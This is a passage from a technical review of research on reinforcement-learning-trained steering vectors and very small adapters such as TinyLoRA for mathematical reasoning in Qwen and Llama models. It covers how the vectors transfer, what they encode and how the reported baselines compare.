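Vectors at many layers might produce similar gains because later layers transform them into the same vector. For example, the layers above layer 5 might turn its vector into the one that training finds at layer 15, in which case training at layer 5 would be an indirect way of training at layer 15.

Sinii and colleagues tested this by comparing the streams of the steered and unsteered models. Let s_k be the vector at layer k, and let Δ_t be the change it causes in the stream at token t by the time the stream reaches a later layer l. At layer k itself, Δ_t equals s_k at every token. Further up, it can vary, because the layers in between respond to the text. They took two averages of the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles:

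- **Consistency across tokens:** the average of cos(Δ_t, Δ_u) for different tokens t and u. A high value means the change is still close to a single fixed direction.
- **Match with the later vector:** the average of cos(Δ_t, s_l), where s_l is the vector from a separate training run at layer l. A high value means the early vector has turned into the later one.

For the vector at layer 14 of Qwen, the figures are:

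| Measured at layer | Consistency across tokens | Match with the vector trained there |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| 19 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| 22 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 27 | 0.71 | 0.15 |

So the change keeps a fairly steady direction, but that direction differs from the one learned at the later layers. Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√3584, or 0.017, so even a cosine of 0.05 is probably a little more than chance.

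The vectors are nearly orthogonal only when their layers are far apart. The layer-14 vector had a match of 0.53 with the one at layer 15. The highest match between neighbours in Qwen was 0.68, between layers 23 and 24, where training did badly. Each of those two had a match of only 0.17 with layer 25, which suggests that training settled on a different kind of solution on each side of the troublesome normalisation. In Llama, the match fell off faster, with the layer-9 vector having a match of 0.27 at layer 10 and 0.12 at layer 13.

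These figures rule out the early vector simply turning into the later one, but the change it produces could still contain the later vector, because a cosine doesn't depend on length. For example, if the change at layer 19 were all of s₁₉ plus a perpendicular vector seven times as long, the cosine would be 1/√50, or 0.14, about what Sinii and colleagues measured. One could test this by removing the component of the change along s₁₉ and seeing whether the accuracy gain disappears.

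The differences between the vectors largely disappear by the time the residual stream reaches the output. Sinii and colleagues averaged the change each vector caused at Llama's final layer and found that vectors at most layers, though not the last, pushed the stream in a similar direction.

They also ran the model with two separately trained vectors at once. In Qwen, combining the layer-25 vector with the one at layer 14 or 16 brought the score close to the full set's 42.9. Neighbouring vectors tended to interfere. In Llama, the vectors at layers 9 and 10 scored 24.7 and 23.4 alone but 18.7 together. Each vector was trained to work alone, so two with similar effects probably push the model too far. Vectors farther apart could also interfere. In Qwen, adding the layer-22 vector to the layer-26 vector cut the score from 37.5 to 17.4.

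### Retraining at right angles

Sinii and colleagues tested whether training would find an equally good vector in almost any direction, a possibility raised by the low cosines. At each of layers 14 and 15, they trained a second vector at right angles to the original, then a third at right angles to both. Accuracy fell with each new vector, so the original direction seems better than the alternatives.

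Vectors at right angles can have related effects. In two dimensions, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, yet both push equally far along the first axis. If only that axis affected the answer, they would work equally well. A later vector can therefore reuse part of what made the original effective, though it may have to include more useless or harmful movement. Cai and colleagues later trained longer sequences of such vectors, with much smaller losses.

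### Transfer between related models

Sinii and colleagues also moved complete sets of vectors, one per layer, between models. They used the base, instruction-tuned and maths versions of Qwen2.5 at two sizes, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Versions of the same size have the same number of layers and the same d, so the vectors fit without conversion.

They expressed the result as a fraction of what the recipient gains from its own vectors:

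transfer = (score with donor's vectors − untrained score) / (score with own vectors − untrained score)

A value of 1 means the borrowed vectors work as well as the recipient's own, and a negative value means they reduce performance.

| Recipient | Vectors from base | Vectors from instruct | Vectors from maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B base | 1 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B instruct | 0.94 | 1 | 0.31 |
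| Qwen2.5-1.5B maths | 0.36 | 0.21 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 1 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruct | 0.55 | 1 | −0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B maths | 0.32 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 1 | 0.28 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B instruct | 0.74 | 1 | – |

The 0.94 is a solid result, since the base model's vectors raised the 1.5-billion-parameter instruct model's score from 13.4 to 23.2, close to the 23.8 it reached with its own vectors. The −0.34 reflects a loss of only about one point. It looks large because Qwen2.5-7B instruct, which already scored 35.8, gained only 3.1 points from its own vectors.

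In all three model families, vectors transferred better from base to instruct models than from instruct to base. This is probably because a base model has more to learn, including how to finish and box an answer. Its vectors would then include most of what the instruct model needs, while the instruct model's vectors would leave out what that model could already do.

Some transfer is expected because the versions descend from the same model. Later training changed their weights, but many directions in the residual stream evidently still have much the same effect. Transfer doesn't show that reinforcement learning finds the same direction in each version. A vector trained on one version can raise another version's score through a different mechanism from that version's own vector, just as vectors at different layers of one model do. Comparing the vectors layer by layer would test this more directly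 than comparing scores.

Transfer can also depend heavily on the prompt. The 0.74 for Llama comes from a setup in which both versions saw the same template, which tells the model to put its reasoning and its answer between tags. Sinii and colleagues repeated the experiment with the instruct model's usual template, which asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer. With the same base-model vectors, trained with the tag template, the instruct model scored 11.7, against 11.8 with no vectors, which puts transfer at about zero. A general direction for better mathematical reasoning should still have helped under a different template, so much of what transferred in the first setup was probably tied to that prompt.

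## What the trained vectors encode

Sinii and colleagues tried two ways to find out what a vector makes the model write, since accuracy scores and cosines between vectors don't reveal this. In 2025 they looked up which words each vector points towards. Later, in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, they inserted the vectors of the last two layers at particular points in the model and measured the effect on accuracy.

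### The logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. A model normally multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix only after the last layer. The logit lens does this after an earlier layer, skipping the rest, and lists the tokens with the highest scores.

A steering vector has the same d numbers as the residual stream, so one can read it the same way. If U_v is the unembedding vector of token v, Sinii and colleagues score each token by the cosine

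c(v) = (s · U_v) / (‖s‖ ‖U_v‖)

A high positive cosine means the vector pushes the residual stream towards v, and a negative one means it pushes away. The numerator, s · U_v, is the amount the vector would add to the token's logit if applied just before the unembedding, ignoring the final normalisation. Dividing by the two vectors' lengths stops tokens with long unembedding vectors from dominating the list. It also discards the strength of the push, so the cosine ranks the tokens but doesn't measure how much more likely each one becomes.

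For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on GSM8K, Sinii and colleagues took the 50 highest-scoring tokens at each layer and gave them to OpenAI's o3 model to translate and sort into topics. They discuss three layers:

| Layer | Typical tokens | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | tostring, ComponentFixture, .SQL; also Antonio, Pelosi, Switzerland | The model draws on parallels between code and formal mathematics. GSM8K problems are full of names. |
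| 17 | correctness, precision, necessity, confirmation, derive | The model checks each step before going on. |
| 30 | because, therefore, however, with French, German, Russian and Chinese equivalents | The model ties its statements together. |

They call the vectors "highly interpretable", and the EMNLP abstract by Sinii and colleagues likewise describes the directions as coherent.

### Weaknesses of the token clusters

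Sinii and colleagues prompted o3 to name the main topics that unite the biggest subsets of tokens, which assumes that such topics exist. They did not give o3 a list from a random direction for comparison, and it might well have found topics there too. Words with similar meanings tend to have similar unembedding vectors, so a direction that happens to lie near "because" will probably also lie near its Chinese translation. Ten related tokens on a list are therefore much weaker evidence that a vector encodes a topic than ten independent matches would be.

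The interpretations are also very flexible. "Pelosi" is not a typical name in a grade-school word problem. If the layer-2 list had been about cooking, one could have explained it by the many recipe problems in GSM8K. Even if the layer-17 vector points towards "correctness", that doesn't show that the model checks its work at layer 17.

Two random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. But the list keeps only the best matches from a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and the best of that many random draws would be around 0.07. The 2025 readout gives no cosines for its clusters. For a vector trained at Llama's last layer, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* reports cosines of 0.12 for "final", 0.11 for "Step" and 0.08 or 0.09 for the other eight tokens in the top ten. Most of these are barely above chance, though the comparison is rough because real unembedding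 vectors are not spread evenly in all directions. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the top token, "To", has a cosine of 0.37, which is far too high to be luck.

Sinii and colleagues acknowledge the most basic problem with the logit lens, which is that it ignores everything the later layers do to the vector. Only one layer follows layer 30 of Llama, but 29 follow layer 2. When they trained a vector at layer 2 alone, the consistency of its effect across tokens had dropped to 0.27 by layer 11. By then the model has turned the same vector added at every token into a change that depends heavily on the text, and the tokens nearest to the original vector may have little to do with that change.

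Cai and colleagues compared the trained vectors with random directions. They rescaled each trained vector to a standard length, multiplied it by the unembedding matrix and applied the softmax to get token probabilities. They then divided the entropy of these probabilities by the largest value possible for that vocabulary, so that 1 means all tokens are equally likely. Random directions averaged 0.95. The trained vectors from low and middle layers had about the same value, and their top tokens at layers 2 to 20 were mostly word fragments and symbols with no common theme. These were also the layers where the vectors worked well.

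Entropy alone can't rule out clusters like those in Llama, because fifty moderately favoured tokens would hardly change it in a vocabulary of this size. The token lists are stronger counterevidence, but they don't directly refute the Llama readout, because they come from different models and from vectors trained to imitate a model that had already been through reinforcement learning.

From about layer 26, the entropy fell below the random level, and "Wait", "But", "perhaps" and "Alternatively" moved up the lists. Reasoning models use these words when reconsidering what they have just written, but steering got worse at these layers. Cai and colleagues point out that such words help only in some places, while a fixed vector pushes towards them at every token. A vector's readability is therefore not a reliable guide to how well it steers.

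Their measurements of the training signal fit this account. The average cosine between the directions in which different tokens pull the vector during training was about 0.02 at low and middle layers and about 0.14 near the output. The directions are more closely aligned near the output, which may be why the vectors there are easier to read, but this alignment is not enough to make them work.

### The last layer and the first word

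The last layer is the one place where the logit lens should be nearly right, because only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after it. A vector added there can't change what earlier layers compute, and can only make some tokens more likely and others less likely.

Sinii and colleagues checked this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They took 1,000 DeepScaleR prompts and computed, at each position of the generated text, how much the last-layer vector changed the probability of every token:

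Δp = p(with vector) − p(without vector)

The biggest increases were for "To", with and without a leading space, mostly at the first token of the solution. The vector pushes towards "To" at every position, but this matters only where "To" was already a plausible next token, as it is at the start of a solution.

Sinii and colleagues then removed the vector and put "To" at the start of the untrained model's answer. Accuracy over the six tests rose by 10 to 11 points, both with greedy decoding and with sampling. They put this at about three quarters of the gain from the last-layer vector. That is right for greedy decoding, where the vector adds 13.9 points, but at temperature 1 the vector adds 16.1 points and the prefix recovers closer to two thirds.

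This is much better evidence than a list of tokens, because it tests the interpretation by intervening. If the vector mostly works by choosing the first word, choosing that word by hand should give most of the benefit, and it does. With greedy decoding, full fine-tuning improves this model by 21.2 points, and adding the word "To" gets about half of that. One word can't contain a method for solving competition problems, so the untrained model must already have been able to write those solutions but often began in a way that led to worse ones.

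It is less clear why "To" helps. Presumably it leads the model to write a sentence like "To solve this problem, we need to find...", followed by a worked solution. The gain could come from better reasoning or from the model finishing and boxing its answer more often, and the accuracy scores don't show which. Sinii and colleagues compared the prefix only with no prefix, not with other openings such as "We" or "Let", so other ordinary openings might help as much.

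The same effect is weaker in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its last-layer vector aligns slightly better with "final" than with "Step", but "Step" gets the largest increase in probability, again at the first position, possibly because "final" is rarely a plausible way to start a solution. Putting "Step" at the start of the untrained model's answer raised its accuracy with both decoding methods. With greedy decoding, the prefix improved accuracy more than the vector, which had gained only 0.1 points. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector helps at the first word but does some harm at later ones because it stays active.

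Training on open-s1, a different set of maths problems, also produced "To" and "Step", so these words aren't specific to DeepScaleR, but they probably do depend on the model. The "Wait" and "Alternatively" that Cai and colleagues found near the output come from models that had already learned to write long chains of reasoning, and a better opening word helps such models less.

### Tracing the second-to-last vector through the final block

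The vector at the second-to-last layer scores higher than the one at the last layer, by about 7 points in Qwen and 5 in Llama. The earlier vector passes through one more block (the attention and feed-forward parts of the last layer), so something in that block must cause the difference.

Sinii and colleagues used a form of path patching, which lets a change reach some parts of a network but not others. If accuracy holds up when the change doesn't reach a part, that part isn't needed for the change to work. They added the same trained vector s to the residual stream at one of three points: x, where the stream enters the final block; y, after attention; or z, after the feed-forward block.

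| Setup | Vector enters at | Parts that can respond to it | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | x | Attention and feed-forward | Full gain | Full gain |
| Skip attention | y | Feed-forward only | Over half the gain | About 70% of the gain |
| Skip layer | z | Neither | About as good as the last-layer vector | Close to the last-layer vector |

In all three setups the vector still reaches the unembedding directly through the residual stream. The skip-layer result shows that this direct route is useful by itself.

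Sinii and colleagues conclude from the skip-attention result that the feed-forward block is the main contributor. For Qwen, "over half" is weak support for this. The last-layer vector has only the direct route and adds 16.1 points, compared with 23.2 for the second-to-last vector. The direct route alone could therefore account for more than half of the gain.

Another of their experiments gives better evidence for this. They trained a new Qwen vector at y, between attention and the feed-forward block, and it scored 38.8. A vector trained after the feed-forward block scored 30.4. The main difference is that only the first vector passes through the feed-forward block, which adds about 8 points. The second-to-last vector also passes through attention, but this adds nothing further.

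### Queries, keys and values

Skipping attention reduced the original Qwen vector's accuracy somewhat, and Sinii and colleagues wanted to know which part of attention was responsible. An attention layer consists of several heads. Each head multiplies the stream at every position by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far and turns the results into weights that add up to 1. Its output is the weighted average of the values.

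A constant does something different in each of the three. Added to every query, it makes the head favour certain keys, which changes where the head looks. Added to every key, it shifts all the comparisons for a given query by the same amount, and the softmax ignores a shift that is the same for everything. (Qwen and Llama rotate their keys according to position, so in these models the shift doesn't cancel exactly and acts as a preference for certain distances.)

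Added to the values, the constant comes straight out the other side. Let α_j be the weight on token j, u_j the head's input there and W_V its value matrix. With s added at every token, the output is

Σ α_j (u_j + s) W_V = Σ α_j u_j W_V + (Σ α_j) s W_V = Σ α_j u_j W_V + s W_V

because the weights add up to 1. If the head puts weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on three tokens, it collects 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 of the same vector, which makes one whole vector. With weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 it collects exactly the same. The head's output matrix W_O then turns this into s W_V W_O, another constant, and adds it to the residual stream.

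A steering vector that passes through a value head becomes a second steering vector, added just before the feed-forward block. The attention pattern doesn't affect this second vector, and the vector moves no information between tokens.

In Qwen, Sinii and colleagues inserted the vector into one projection of one attention head at a time. Inserting it into the values of head 1 restored accuracy to the level of the unmodified vector. Inserting it into the queries or keys of any head, or the values of most heads, made little difference. They conclude that the vector acts directly on the unembedding and through the feed-forward block, and relies little on attention to move information.

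This derivation leaves out the normalisation before attention. In the real model, the vector is added before that step, which rescales it by an amount that depends on the token. The patching adds it afterwards at full size, so a patch may affect the head more or less strongly than the vector normally does. Sinii and colleagues call ignoring the normalisation a strong assumption. They defend it by noting that the vector trained after attention matched the original. But that experiment shows that a vector can work well without acting through attention, and the original could still act through it.

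*BEFT* (2026) compared training the query, key and value biases in ordinary fine-tuning of language models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, and found that value biases generally gave the best results when training data was scarce. This is only indirect support, because the tasks didn't involve reinforcement learning, but it is consistent with the algebra, since a value bias always reaches the attention output while a key bias can cancel out in the softmax.

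In Llama, however, inserting the vector into any single query, key or value left accuracy near the skip-attention level. Sinii and colleagues then steered whole heads, first one at a time and then all but one, and no single head closed the gap. Several heads may be contributing together. Architecture may also explain part of the difference from Qwen, which has only four sets of values per layer, shared among its heads, while Llama has eight. A Llama vector trained at a position after attention scored 19.9, practically the same as the original. So Llama doesn't need attention to get this gain either, although its original vector appears to make some use of it.

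Sinii and colleagues show a few examples of how the vector changes Qwen's text when it is added after attention. It raises the probability of "To" at the start. Later, it makes words for work in progress more likely, such as "calculations" where the model would have written "solution", and they suggest that this may make the model less likely to wrap up too early. It also raises the probability of line breaks and the symbol that starts a Python comment, which often come before a block of mathematics. These explanations are plausible guesses from individual examples. Nobody has tested them as the "To" prefix was tested, which could be done by forcing "calculations" in the same places and measuring accuracy.

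### The middle layers

The last two layers are the easiest to analyse, but a single vector helps most in the middle layers, such as 14 and 16 in Qwen and 9 in Llama. Sinii and colleagues do not explain these middle-layer vectors.

The methods that worked near the output are hard to apply at earlier layers. The logit lens is least reliable when many layers follow. Patching is possible in principle, but a vector at Qwen's layer 14 passes through 13 more blocks, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. Including or removing the vector from the input to each of these 26 parts gives about 67 million combinations. Testing one part at a time would be feasible, but it can miss parts that work together, as Llama's heads seem to do within a single block.

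At the end of the network, most vectors shift the residual stream in a similar direction on average, in both Qwen and Llama. For any two Qwen vectors at layers 0 to 26, the average changes had a cosine of at least 0.75, while the last-layer vector's change had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the others. The middle vectors therefore resemble the second-to-last one in their average effect, and probably do more than choose an opening word. But averaging removes differences between tokens, and those differences are the most important part of the effect if Cai and colleagues are right that middle-layer vectors work because later layers adapt them to the context.

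The trained vectors may not encode any single thing. Cai and colleagues trained eight sets of vectors one after another on a science test, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. They kept each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones at its layer. The model scored 67.5 percent with the first set and 62.0 percent with the eighth. If eight perpendicular directions work almost equally well, the tokens closest to one of them can't be essential to how it works. The later layers must be turning quite different vectors into similar improvements, and an explanation would have to describe what those layers do.

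The causal experiments also used vectors trained individually. The vectors in a full set, which comes closest to matching full fine-tuning, are trained together, so different layers can contribute different parts of the overall effect. The last-layer vector in a full set might still make "To" more likely as the first word, or an earlier layer's vector might influence the first word while the last-layer vector does something else.

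## Training as few as thirteen parameters

One steering vector per layer of Qwen2.5-7B adds up to 100,352 trained parameters. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train only 13 parameters in the instruction-tuned version of this model, and reported that its GSM8K score rose from 76 to 91 percent. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes the weight matrices instead of adding a bias.

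### From LoRA to TinyLoRA

A LoRA adapter can't be very small, because its thin matrices have to be as long as the weight matrix they modify. Even at rank 1, adapters on all the weight matrices of Llama-3.1-8B have about 3 million parameters in total.

An earlier method, LoRA-XS, gets round this by reusing directions that the weights already contain. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

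W = σ₁p₁q₁ᵀ + σ₂p₂q₂ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the input's component along a direction p, multiplies it by σ, and outputs the result along another direction q. The pieces run from strongest to weakest, so σ₁ is the largest multiplier. LoRA-XS keeps the r strongest pieces, with their p's as the columns of U, their q's as the columns of V and their σ's on the diagonal of Σ. It freezes all three matrices and trains only R, which has r rows and r columns:

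W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ

At r = 1, that leaves one trained number per weight matrix. TinyLoRA goes further by building R from fixed random matrices P₁ to P_u:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

Training now changes only v₁ to v_u, and several weight matrices can share these numbers. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven weight matrices each, four in attention and three in the feed-forward block, so one number per matrix gives 196 parameters. If up to 16 matrices share a number, 13 parameters are enough, which is presumably where the 13 comes from. If all 196 matrices share one number, there is only one parameter. Each matrix keeps its own U, Σ and V, so the same number changes each matrix differently.

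The 13 parameters take up 26 bytes at two bytes each. This excludes the frozen parts, because anyone with the model can recompute the SVD and regenerate the random matrices from a seed.

This update depends on the input, unlike a bias. In the simplest case, with r = 1 and P = 1, training changes σ₁ to (1 + v)σ₁. If σ₁ is 10 and v is 0.05, inputs with components of 2, 0 and −2 along p₁ give outputs of 21, 0 and −21 along q₁, compared with 20, 0 and −20 before training. TinyLoRA thus scales existing signals up or down. With r = 2, the setting in the main experiments, it can also send a signal from one direction to the other. Morris and colleagues found that larger values of r did worse, perhaps because the extra frozen directions made the few trained numbers harder to optimise.

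### The GSM8K result and its baseline

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, making three passes over the 7,500 GSM8K training problems with four rollouts per problem. They tried seven learning rates at each adapter size and kept the best. Training a single parameter added about 4 points to the untrained score of 76 percent. With 13 parameters the model reached 91 percent, and with 120 it reached 95. They also write that 120 parameters recovered 95 percent of the gain from full fine-tuning. This is consistent with the scores if full fine-tuning reached about 96 percent, in which case 13 parameters recovered three quarters of the gain.

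However, the 76 percent baseline is doubtful. Another table in the same paper lists a score of 88.2 for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With that baseline, training 13 parameters would have added about 3 points instead of 15.

Morris and colleagues took the 88.2 from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which applied reinforcement learning to ten open base models. In that paper, the 88.2 and the other five scores in the row belong to the Qwen2.5-7B base model, so the 88.2 has the wrong label and can't serve as the instruct model's baseline. Zeng and colleagues used greedy decoding and a chat prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer.

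The developers' own figure is a better baseline, and it makes the gains even smaller. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 91.6 percent on GSM8K for the 7B instruct model before this training. Against that baseline, training 13 parameters gained nothing and training 120 gained 3.4 points.

Prompts and answer-checking programs differ, so the model may have scored 76 percent in Morris and colleagues' setup. If so, most of the 15-point gain brought the model to a level it could already reach in another setup. The researchers don't explain the discrepancy.

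Baseline scores for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct vary widely. Their table gives the model 76.0 percent on GSM8K before their training, while *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* gives it 86.7. In a separate experiment, they trained the model with all layers sharing parameters and reached 70 percent. They describe this as an improvement of over 10 points, so the model must have started below 60. With 100 trained parameters it averaged 74 percent, still below the table's score before training.

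### Harder problems

For a broader test, Morris and colleagues trained on 8,523 harder problems and averaged the scores over GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME24 and AMC23. Parentheses show the share of the gain recovered. Where a row lists two sizes, the larger is for the 3B model.

| Trained parameters | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
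| 13 or 16 | 37.1 (29%) | 50.1 (66%) | – |
| 49 or 63 | 39.9 (47%) | 49.6 (62%) | – |
| 196 or 252 | 45.0 (80%) | 53.2 (87%) | 43.7 (29%) |
| 392 or 504 | 46.1 (88%) | 54.4 (95%) | 52.8 (70%) |
| 100,352 or 129,024 | 46.9 (93%) | 54.6 (96%) | 55.0 (80%) |
| All | 48.0 | 55.2 | 59.5 |

The mislabelled base-model scores are in the top and bottom rows of the 7B instruct column. If Morris and colleagues trained the base model and only the label is wrong, the shares in that column are correct. If they trained the instruct model, the shares combine scores from two starting models and mean little. For example, the 13-parameter model's score of 74.6 on MATH-500 is below the 75.5 that the developers report on MATH for the untrained instruct model. Sinii and colleagues found that this instruct model gained only 3.1 points from a vector at every layer, on a slightly different set of tests.

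The last column is more reliable because its label matches the model that Zeng and colleagues tested. Training one number per weight matrix recovered only 29 percent of the gain, but training two per matrix, 392 parameters in total, recovered 70 percent. That is remarkable for so few parameters, but less surprising given that Sinii and colleagues gained 10 to 11 points on the same model, using different tests, by starting its answers with the word "To".

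### Larger models and other model families

For each size of Qwen2.5 instruct model, Morris and colleagues also looked for the smallest adapter that reached 95 percent of full fine-tuning's performance on GSM8K. They report that larger models needed fewer trained parameters, and suggest that models with trillions of parameters may need only a handful of trained parameters for many tasks.

The threshold seems to be a share of the final score, so models that score well before training reach it more easily. If full fine-tuning takes the 7B model to 96 percent, the threshold is 91.2 percent, which is below the score its developers report for the untrained model. Some of the trend may therefore reflect larger models having little room to improve on GSM8K.

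Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Llama took about 500 parameters to reach 85 percent on GSM8K and barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have been pretrained on similar problems, which would leave less to learn during reinforcement learning.

*How Low Can You Go* (2026) reports a separate test of TinyLoRA on several model families. With at most four numbers in the trained vector, accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 changed by no more than 1.9 points in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Llama and Mistral had room to improve, since rank-32 LoRA added about 19 points to each on GSM8K. The paper explains that the useful direction isn't among the random ones TinyLoRA can reach.

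In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, training a few parameters achieved much of LoRA's gain when the model sampled its answers. With greedy decoding, the untrained model started higher and had less room to improve, as in the experiments with steering vectors. DeepSeek-Math-7B, also specialised in mathematics, hardly improved with TinyLoRA, so maths-heavy pretraining alone doesn't explain Qwen's advantage.

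### How much information a reward carries

Supervised training did much worse than reinforcement learning at these sizes. When Morris and colleagues trained the 7B model to reproduce the answers in the dataset, it scored 83 percent with 13 parameters and 84 percent with 120. They estimate that supervised training needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

They explain this by the amount of information in the training signal. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit per rollout. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the reward carries on average

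H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. That is 1 bit when p is 0.5, about 0.47 when p is 0.9, and nothing when the model always succeeds or always fails.

A written demonstration provides far more information, since supervised training makes the model predict every token of it. At about one bit per token, a typical figure for language-model datasets, a 200-token solution contains around 200 bits. Many of these bits concern wording that doesn't affect the answer, but supervised training doesn't separate them from the rest, so the model uses capacity to fit them all. In reinforcement learning, irrelevant wording appears about equally often in right and wrong rollouts, so its effects on the update roughly cancel.

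Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, an article that John Schulman and others at the AI company published in September 2025, puts the one-bit limit more formally. The policy-gradient update from one rollout is G = aS, where a is the advantage and S = ∇ log π(y | x). S depends only on the model and the text it wrote, so the update can reveal something about which answers earn rewards only through a. In symbols,

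I(G; reward function) ≤ H(a)

where I is the number of bits that G reveals about the reward function, given S and the training so far, and H(a) is the entropy of the advantage. With a 0-or-1 reward and a known baseline, H(a) is at most one bit.

Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 MATH problems with 32 rollouts each, which provides at most 320,000 bits of information. A rank-1 LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters, so by this argument it has ample room. It matched full fine-tuning on GSM8K and MATH when each method used its own best learning rate. They chose a Llama base model because Qwen's pretraining data makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. This is firmer evidence than the TinyLoRA results, but the adapter is more than 200,000 times larger than one with 13 parameters.

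The bit count doesn't explain why 13 parameters should be enough. The GSM8K run had 7,500 × 4 × 3 = 90,000 rollouts, so the rewards could have carried up to 90,000 bits, while thirteen 16-bit numbers can hold only 208. The bit count is only an upper limit on what reinforcement learning may need to store, and the amount it needs depends on the task and the model.

An update of 208 bits does have one clear consequence, which is that it can't contain the answers to thousands of training problems. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to turn this into guarantees about performance on new problems. The simplest version of such a guarantee starts from the fact that b bits can encode only 2^b different updates. With n training problems, there is a 95 percent probability that accuracy on new problems from the same source falls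 short of training accuracy by no more than

√((b ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n)

This comes to about 10 percentage points for 13 parameters and 7,500 problems, and about 30 points for 120 parameters. For a rank-1 LoRA it is far above 100 points, a value too large to guarantee anything.

The comparison with supervised training has a weakness that Morris and colleagues partly acknowledge. The policy-gradient formula in their argument multiplies each rollout's gradient by its reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, that amounts to supervised training on the model's own correct solutions. But their supervised runs used GSM8K's human-written reference solutions, whose style is quite different from the model's. Reinforcement learning may therefore have done better because its training text was easier for the model to learn from. Training the 13 parameters on correct solutions sampled from the model would separate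 the effect of the text from the effect of the reward.

### Small adapters on a model that already reasons

In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about small adapters. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, already distilled from R1, on about 17,400 maths problems using over a dozen methods, and averaged the scores over six tests.

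| Method | What it trains | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 40.5 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | One column and one row per weight matrix | 40.5 |
| VeRA | Scaling vectors around frozen random matrices | 40.7 |
| LayerNorm tuning | The parameters of the normalisation steps | 41.8 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | Thin matrices with 32 columns or rows | 42.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight | 44.9 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning needs a minimum trainable capacity, and that the smallest methods fall below it. They list the rank-1 adapter at 0.0015 percent of the model, but it should be about 0.05 percent, or roughly a million parameters, since the rank-32 adapter is 1.55 percent. So an adapter tens of thousands of times larger than the 13-parameter one gained nothing in their experiments, although Thinking Machines had found rank 1 as good as full fine-tuning.

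The learning rate may explain much of the conflict, because a small adapter that trains too slowly looks just like one that lacks capacity. Yin and colleagues used 10⁻⁵ for every method in the main comparison, and the alternatives they tried for LoRA were all lower. Thinking Machines found that LoRA works best at about ten times the rate for full fine-tuning, and Morris and colleagues tried rates up to 2 × 10⁻⁴.

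The differences are also small compared with other variation in the same experiments. Switching the training objective to GRPO lowered the LoRA score from 42.5 to 40.5, and Yin and colleagues describe the differences between objectives as statistically insignificant. Reducing the rank from 32 to 1 lowered the score by the same 2 points, but they treat that drop as evidence of a capacity limit.

Lack of capacity can't explain some of their failures. IA³, which only rescales activations, ended at 22.3 percent, far below the untrained model's 40.5. An adapter that couldn't learn anything would have left the score unchanged, so training must have made the model worse. PiSSA, which trains the strongest SVD directions of each weight matrix, fell to 0.2 percent. Yin and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning's tendency to avoid those directions, but TinyLoRA uses only those directions.

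*Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports a case where larger adapters did worse. With Qwen3-8B and a batch size of 256, LoRA at ranks 64 to 256 finished with a training accuracy of 6 percent or less, while rank 8 reached 20.3 percent. These were single runs, but the larger adapters can't have failed because they had too few parameters. Whether an adapter learns evidently depends on both its size and how well the training procedure suits it.

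The starting model probably matters too. The distilled model had already learned to write long solutions, and full fine-tuning added only 4.4 points. Morris and colleagues suggest that a few parameters are enough on GSM8K because the model already has the knowledge and only needs to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. If so, tiny adapters should help least on models whose style has already been changed by earlier training, like the one Yin and colleagues used.

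## Training the vectors without correct answers

In *Label-Free Steering*, Vakada and colleagues trained steering vectors without reference answers, rewarding a rollout when it agreed with the model's most common answer to the same problem. This reward comes from test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025 to train a model on the unlabelled test problems themselves. The method is otherwise much the same as Sinii and colleagues'. It trains one vector per layer, which comes to 100,352 numbers in each of the two models used, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

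### The majority-vote reward

The model samples 32 to 64 rollouts per problem, and the most common final answer becomes the label. A rollout gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the label and −1 otherwise. GRPO then computes advantages from these rewards as usual.

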